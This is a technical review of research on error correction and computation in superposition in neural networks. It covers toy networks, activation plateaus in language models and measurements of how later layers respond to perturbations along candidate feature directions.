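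The two inputs of each AND had almost identical weights on neurons that raised the output. For example, x₃ and x₁₁, which formed an AND, both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Negative biases let these neurons respond strongly when both inputs were present. Inputs x₃ and x₄ belonged to different ANDs, and their codes shared only neurons 0 and 4.

Those two shared neurons still wrongly raise the output somewhat when x₃ and x₄ are both present. Other neurons counteract this by lowering the output. One of these, neuron 3, has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄, so it responds strongly to this incorrect pair. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so the inputs from the correct pair mostly cancel. This is similar to the inhibition that Elhage and colleagues found in the absolute-value network, but here it separates correct pairs from incorrect ones.

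The pattern was regular enough that Adler and colleagues could recover formulas from the weights. For each input, they found the other input whose absolute weights correlated most closely with its own. With enough training data, this method almost always identified all the pairs.

The network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so each AND could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produces shared codes because there are many more ways to arrange shared codes than separate ones. If so, finding a shared code does not show that a network had too few neurons for separate ones.

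Their results on harder formulas give less support for computation in superposition. They trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons on formulas whose clauses each combine four inputs. Training error began to grow when the number of clauses reached about the number of neurons, which is where superposition should start to help. The networks also had only one output, so they never had to pass on the value of each clause separately. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the routing pattern than for any large gain in capacity.

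### Training a network to remove noise

Hänni and colleagues designed their correction layer by hand. One of them later trained networks on a denoising task to see what they would learn. Each input is a long vector with one entry per feature. Two or three entries are 1, the rest are 0, and every entry has a little random noise added. The network has to output the vector without the noise, using a hidden layer with fewer neurons than there are features. One network had 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons.

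The experimenters changed the loss and the activation function to make the task easier to analyze. Almost every correct output is zero, so a network trained with ordinary squared error could do well by always outputting zero. They rebalanced the loss to prevent this. They also replaced the ReLU with tanh(x)³, which is almost flat near zero and levels off for large values. It turns 0.1 into 0.001 but 1.5 into 0.74, so it suppresses small noise and passes on strong signals.

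When the hidden layer was wider than the input, each neuron was used for at most one feature, and the weights took only a few distinct values. When it was narrower, features had to share neurons. The input weights still formed clusters, with magnitudes near 0 or 1.5 in one small network, but they varied irregularly within each cluster, and the connections between features and neurons looked random.

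The proposed explanation comes from physics, where a system is "frustrated" if it cannot satisfy all its constraints at once. Ideally, no two features would overlap, but the layer is too narrow for that. Many random arrangements are about equally good, and training settles into one of them. The small variations in the weights compensate for the particular overlaps in that arrangement. This agrees with Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's finding that a designed code works as well as the learned one.

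The denoising network shows that training can find a shared code for removing noise, but the experimenters helped by choosing a nonlinearity that filters small values by itself. With the more usual GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and a softmax loss, the weights formed a more complicated pattern. Each feature in the network's input also starts on its own coordinate with independent noise, whereas a correction layer in a deep network has to start from features that already overlap.

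### What one layer leaves out

A network with one computing layer usually receives exact inputs, so it has no accumulated noise to remove, and no later layer has to use its outputs. In a deeper network, if five layers each shrank the signal to 0.81 of its size, only about 35 percent would remain, and scaling the signal back up would scale up the leaks too.

Adding noise to the input is one way to imitate a deeper network. Linsefors, who co-wrote *Circuits in Superposition 2*, reports a preliminary experiment of this kind in a footnote. Networks with one computing layer connected each circuit to only a few neurons when their inputs were noisy, but not when the inputs were clean. This agrees with the prediction that networks block noise by limiting how many neurons each circuit uses.

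Linsefors also points out that training on squared error does little to keep circuits apart, and that the networks sometimes placed two circuits on exactly the same neurons. Linsefors doesn't count such complete overlap as computation in superposition, but still regards the result as weak evidence because the network had to avoid amplifying noise either way.

A sparse code alone does not show that a network is correcting noise. The network trained on fourth powers connected each feature to about a tenth of its neurons with no added noise. Its loss favored small overlaps even when the inputs were clean. By contrast, in Newgas's all-pairs task, which also had clean inputs, every neuron contributed to every output.

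Random input noise is also an imperfect substitute for interference. The noise varies independently between inputs, while interference depends on the weights and recurs whenever the same features are active. Training can adapt a network to recurring errors, for example by adding an inhibiting connection between two features, but it can build only general protection against random noise. Testing whether networks correct errors across layers requires networks with several computing layers that have to reuse their own noisy results.

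### Does training favour error correction?

*Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) suggests on theoretical grounds that learning might favour error correction even when the task doesn't call for it. Bayesian learning spreads probability over all parameter settings according to how well they fit the data, so a solution receives more total probability if many nearby settings also fit well. A solution can achieve this by using fewer parameters, because changes to unused parameters do no harm, or by tolerating errors.

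Murfet illustrates this with computer programs whose symbols have a small chance of being misread. If misreading a certain symbol always gives the wrong answer, a misreading rate of 1 percent makes 1 percent of answers wrong. If the program instead runs three times and takes a majority vote, with independent misreadings, only 0.03 percent of answers are wrong. Errors stay below 1 percent for misreading rates up to 1 percent with a single run, and up to about 6 percent with the vote. More of the settings near the voting program therefore fit the data, so Bayesian learning favors it, all else being equal.

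A commenter on the post connects this to superposition, proposing that training selects many short programs that run side by side and constantly repair the interference between them. This goes well beyond Murfet's argument, which concerns errors in the program. Those errors correspond to changes in a network's weights, while interference affects the activations that the weights act on. Majority voting protects against both, but a network could tolerate changes to its weights without removing any interference. Murfet also stresses that no one understands how Bayesian learning relates to neural network training, or knows whether such training favors error correction. He suggests "backup heads", attention heads in transformers that take over when others stop working, as a possible example.

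## Tests for error correction in language models

Researchers could analyze the small networks in the previous section because they had chosen the features themselves. Nobody has a verified list of a language model's features, so researchers look for a side effect that error correction should have. They change the activations partway through a computation and measure how strongly later layers respond.

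The argument behind the most specific of these tests has four steps:

1. A network that computes in superposition over many layers has to suppress interference, or the noise builds up.
2. The suppression has to favour feature directions, keeping signals that lie along them and removing the rest.
3. Later layers should therefore respond more to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features.
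4. Language models show this pattern.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, named feature-specific error correction and ran the first test of it in language models. As an illustration, suppose later layers ignore any change of less than 0.4 in a feature's reading. They would respond to a perturbation of length 0.5 along one feature direction, because it changes that feature's reading by 0.5. They would ignore a perturbation of the same length split evenly between two perpendicular feature directions, because it changes each reading by only 0.35. They would also ignore one of that length in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, which changes a typical reading by about 0.008.

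The first three steps derive a prediction from the theory, but the conclusion infers computation in superposition as a likely explanation of the observed pattern. The strength of that inference depends on how often the pattern would appear without computation in superposition. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent probability that a model computes in superposition and thinks that such computation always produces the pattern. If half of the models that don't compute in superposition also produced it, observing the pattern would raise the probability to only 67 percent. If one in ten did, the probability would rise to 91 percent.

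### Activation plateaus

An earlier and simpler prediction was that small perturbations of any kind should have little effect. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim report from Apollo Research. They took activations near the start of the model from short pieces of web text, rotated them toward random directions while keeping their length fixed, and measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They began to change immediately when the starting points were artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The region around a real activation where the probabilities barely change is called an activation plateau.

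Error correction would explain the plateau. If about 100 of 20,000 features are active, a random perturbation adds a little to the readings of thousands of inactive features, but each reading stays below its threshold.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar regions in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. When the prompts called for different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped partway, then stayed nearly constant again. For two prompts about a dusty book that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a fairly steady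 rate.

Untrained models showed no such jumps, so the architecture alone does not produce them. The jumps sharpened with training and were sharper in larger models. The stable regions are also much larger than the regions in which no neuron switches on or off. A path that crossed one boundary between stable regions typically changed the sign of hundreds or thousands of gates, the units that switch parts of an MLP layer on and off.

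Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but reported Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and made it their main test model. The two studies perturbed activations differently, which may explain the disagreement, but neither study resolves it.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large become flatter, and their edges steeper, as the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement grows. Holding the MLP outputs fixed along the path eliminated the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus as the original.

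These results fit the theory that MLP layers with thresholds remove noise a little at a time. They would also fit a network that sorts its inputs into categories over several layers, whether or not its features overlap.

Knowing which features are active may not be enough to reproduce a plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, assembled artificial activations from a sparse autoencoder's features. The artificial activations lacked the characteristic plateaus, even when they matched the statistics and geometry of real combinations. Either the model uses different features from the autoencoder's, or the construction missed something that matters about how features are arranged.

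### A faulty comparison of directions

Plateaus show that a model tolerates noise, but not that it is more sensitive to feature directions than to others, so Heimersheim and Mendel also compared directions. They used the difference between two real activations as a rough stand-in for a feature direction, since it should involve a few hundred features rather than all of them. Moving an activation toward another real one changed the output at a shorter distance than moving it toward a random point with realistic statistics.

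Two months later, this result looked much weaker. A step from activation x toward another activation y follows the direction y − x, so it also removes part of x. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced these directions with differences between two activations that were both unrelated to x. On about two million tokens, directions built from real activations then had almost the same effect as those built from random ones. Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying he had become less confident in its result on sensitive directions, though the correction did not affect the finding of plateaus.

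Lee and Heimersheim also showed that the choice of random directions matters a lot. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and GPT-2 responds only weakly to directions drawn evenly from the whole space. All the sparse-autoencoder features they tested had larger effects than these directions. The result depended on the autoencoder when the features were compared with random directions whose statistics resembled those of real activations. Features from autoencoders that use fewer features per token had larger effects.

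### Measuring the exponent

The 2026 study compares each pair of candidate directions with mixtures of the same two directions. It works as follows:

1. Take the activation h at the last token of a five-token piece of web text, in an early layer (layer 2 by default). Choose a direction, remove the part of it that lies along h, and scale the rest to a unit vector u.
2. Rotate h toward u by an angle α, which gives cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u. The length ‖h‖ stays the same.
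3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved from its original value. Take the median over 30 pieces of text.
4. Find the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest α at which this distance passes a threshold. The threshold is half the largest response that both directions can reach on their own.
5. Make two directions u₁ and u₂ perpendicular and repeat the measurement for mixtures cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂, with φ from 0 to 90 degrees.
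6. Fit the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1,

where α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone.

Removing the part along h in the first step also prevents the flaw Lee and Heimersheim found, because the direction can no longer contain a subtracted copy of the original activation.

Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so p depends only on how sensitivity to mixtures compares with sensitivity to the pure directions. At p = 2, the boundary of the plateau is a circle in these rescaled coordinates, and mixtures leave the plateau at the same distance as pure directions. Above 2, the boundary bulges outward between the two directions, and as p approaches infinity it approaches a square with sides perpendicular to them.

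For an even mixture of two directions, the sine of the plateau-breaking angle is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either direction alone. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, an even mixture breaks it at 20 degrees when p = 2, at 21.3 degrees when p = 2.42, and at 28.9 degrees when each direction has a completely independent threshold.

### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

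The three colours stored 120 degrees apart in a plane show why p matters for superposition. If we mark the point in every direction from the current activation at which later layers respond, the marks form an ellipse when p = 2. Three numbers determine this ellipse, its two widths and its tilt, so if the marks are equally far out along all three colour directions, it must be a circle. Later layers are then just as sensitive to every other direction in the plane, so they can't favour the three colour directions equally over the rest, although they could favour a single direction.

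In d dimensions the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with d perpendicular axes. If some axes are more sensitive than others, mixtures of the most sensitive features produce a stronger response than the least sensitive feature alone. If all are equally sensitive, the response is equally strong in every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that a response with p = 2 cannot favour more feature directions than there are dimensions.

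A high exponent removes this limit. For the three colours, the marks then form a rounded hexagon with a flat side facing each colour direction and its opposite. The flat sides are closer to the centre than the corners, so the model responds sooner along the colour directions than between them.

An exponent above 2 makes this possible but does not guarantee it. In the study's response formula, each feature contributes the size of its overlap with the perturbation, raised to the power p. For the three colours, these contributions still add up to a perfect circle at p = 4, and the hexagon appears only above that. In high dimensions, where directions overlap much less, smaller exponents can work, but the number of features matters. In 4,096 dimensions with random, equally sensitive directions, the small contributions from all other features add up to as much as a feature's own contribution at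 the following sizes:

| Exponent p | Extra push for an even mixture | Features at which the rest match one feature's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2.42 | 6% | about 20,000 |
| 3 | 12% | about 160,000 |
| 4 | 19% | about 5.6 million |

The fit omits these other contributions because each is small. If their total is large, they respond to pure directions and mixtures alike and pull the fitted exponent toward 2. With 5.6 million features, a true exponent of 4 would be measured as about 2.5. The measured values could therefore understate how strongly a model favours its features.

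### The measured values

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate features:

- **Contrastive directions** are average differences between matched prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33, covering 14 concepts such as wealth and tense, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages.
- **Sparse-autoencoder directions** were the 33 most active features of an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-9B.
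- **MELBO directions** come from an unsupervised method that searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers.

The tests also used three controls: random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (found by principal component analysis, or PCA), and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired prompts. The last control is the strictest because it differs from a contrastive direction only in that the pairs share no concept. The final column of the table gives the extra push that an even mixture needs, calculated from the mean exponent.

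| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p | Extra push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 1% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive result is clearly separate from the controls. The interval for sparse-autoencoder directions barely misses the interval for random differences, and the MELBO interval overlaps the one for random differences. MELBO directions are also less independent evidence, since the method selects them for their effect on later layers. A quadratic response would have only one peak (apart from its mirror image), so finding several separate peaks already suggests an exponent above 2.

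The effect is small even for contrastive directions. Later layers still respond to mixtures, but only after a slightly larger rotation. For wealth and gender, which gave p = 2.40, rotating toward both directions at once produced text about a poor woman.

The contrastive result held in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma 2, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi 1.5 families. It also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the text and the measure of the response. Across all these variations, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. The test used 318 of the 528 possible pairs. It excluded pairs whose directions overlapped by 0.1 or more, because making them perpendicular would distort the concepts.

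In a further test, they rotated 40 contrastive pairs step by step toward random directions. The median exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. A fault that raised p for every pair would not produce this decline, but the test cannot show that the starting directions were true features.

A purely quadratic response can also yield a fitted exponent above 2 for a single pair if the two directions have partly opposite effects on later layers. A cosine of −0.11 between their effects would be enough to give p = 2.42. Averaging over pairs only partly removes the problem. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.2 and half had −0.2, the mean exponent would be about 2.27, because opposing effects raise p more than reinforcing effects lower it. The medians are better evidence, because a symmetric spread of cosines would leave the median at 2. A quadratic response could produce medians of 2.16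 to 2.30 only if candidate features generally tended to oppose each other. Measuring u₁ − u₂ as well as u₁ + u₂ would test for this tendency, because the contours of a quadratic response are ellipses, and an ellipse that bulges toward one of these directions narrows toward the other.

### A check with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the method detects error correction where it exists by applying it to a version of Vaintrob's denoising network. The network had 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. They gave it a fixed random code and tuned only two overall scales instead of training all the weights.

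The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along true feature directions and was highest for the network with the most features per neuron. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the true ones. In one network, the plateau ended at a perturbation size of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features, 4.7 along an even mixture, and about 5.9 along random directions.

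The study treats its values for language models as lower bounds mainly because of this last result. If contrastive directions only approximate the model's features, the true exponent could be above 3 even when the measured one is 2.3. But this argument holds only if the model has such features and the contrastive directions are close to them.

The check supports the measurement more than the theory, because this network is designed to suppress small signals and its input features don't overlap. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't rely much on the exact numbers for similar reasons.

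### Other explanations

A commenter on the GPT-2 report argued in 2024 that plateaus and sensitive directions should appear even without superposition. A model that answers correctly has to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which makes it stable around real activations. If it also reads information along particular directions, changes along those directions will affect its output more than random changes. Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not show whether superposition was present, but replied that correct behaviour doesn't explain how the model stays stable. Some mechanism still has to shrink the perturbation, and thresholds are an obvious candidate.

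The later study goes further, because a p greater than 2 requires a nonlinear response. If a model's response to a perturbation were linear, the squared size of that response would grow with the square of the perturbation's size, and p would be 2, even if the model read information along particular directions.

Thresholds don't require superposition, however. A layer with d perpendicular features and a separate threshold for each would also respond less to mixtures, even though it would have no interference to remove. To rule this out, a study would have to find more favoured directions than the model has dimensions. The 33 contrastive directions are far too few for that, since these models have thousands of dimensions.

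One alternative explanation that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss is that plateaus reflect a general robustness acquired in training, perhaps in the form of broad regions that draw activations in. They reply that, whatever causes the plateaus, the difference in exponents still shows that the network treats the candidate directions preferentially. With this reply they defend the measurement but give up the claim that it detects error correction.

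The other alternative is that real activations lie on a curved surface of fewer dimensions, called a manifold, and that later layers return small deviations to it. This would not require fixed feature directions. A contrastive direction connects two kinds of real text, so it may run roughly along the surface, while a mixture of two concepts could leave it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that this explanation is broadly consistent with their results. It could be tested by comparing mixtures of concepts that often occur together, which should stay closer to the surface, with mixtures of concepts that almost never do. Wealth and gender combine naturally in ordinary text and still gave p = 2.40, which counts somewhat against the manifold explanation, though this is only one pair.

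In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise the exponent p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. Other parts of the network's nonlinear response can evidently produce high exponents too, which makes a high exponent weaker evidence of error correction.

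Sparse-autoencoder directions pass one test and fail a related one. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026), a progress report posted three months before the study, found that contrastive directions broke the plateau after much smaller rotations than random ones, while sparse-autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones. The report presented this as evidence that sparse-autoencoder directions are not the features the model computes with. An exponent of 2.28 does not contradict this finding, because the fit divides out each direction's own sensitivity. A direction can be hard to activate and still be easier to activate than its mixtures, but the theory predicts that true features pass both tests.

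### Corrections between layers and basins

Other researchers have found corrections that need not depend on features. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major families of open models. When they added a perturbation to a layer's input, the strength of the correction changed roughly in proportion to the perturbation's scale. Thresholds, by contrast, remove small changes and pass on large ones. If a layer removed 20 percent of every change, signal and interference would shrink by the same proportion, so the features would be no easier to read.

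The closest follow-up to the 2026 study, published four months later, examines the shape of the plateaus but does not measure p. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models around circles and measured how far each small step moved the output of later layers. Real activations sat in basins, regions where the layers draw nearby points closer together relative to their surroundings. Between two real activations there was usually a barrier, where small steps had large effects. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones tended to share one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of at least 0.938, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

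Many artificial activations shrank at first as they passed through the layers, while real ones grew moderately. After more layers, the artificial activations grew much like real ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as gradual error correction.

They also found basins along directions with known meanings. In Llama, English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins. To make the model continue English text in Chinese, they added the average difference between Chinese and English activations, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On a held-out sample of web text, this method produced a Chinese token 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for the best fixed strength. The share of clearly non-Chinese tokens fell from 8.2 to 6.6 percent.

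The steering result shows that the location of a basin helps predict what the model will write. But such a basin surrounds a whole activation, with all its active features, and a network could learn to pull activations toward familiar states even if it had no more features than dimensions. General robustness therefore explains the barriers between languages at least as well as a separate threshold for each feature does.
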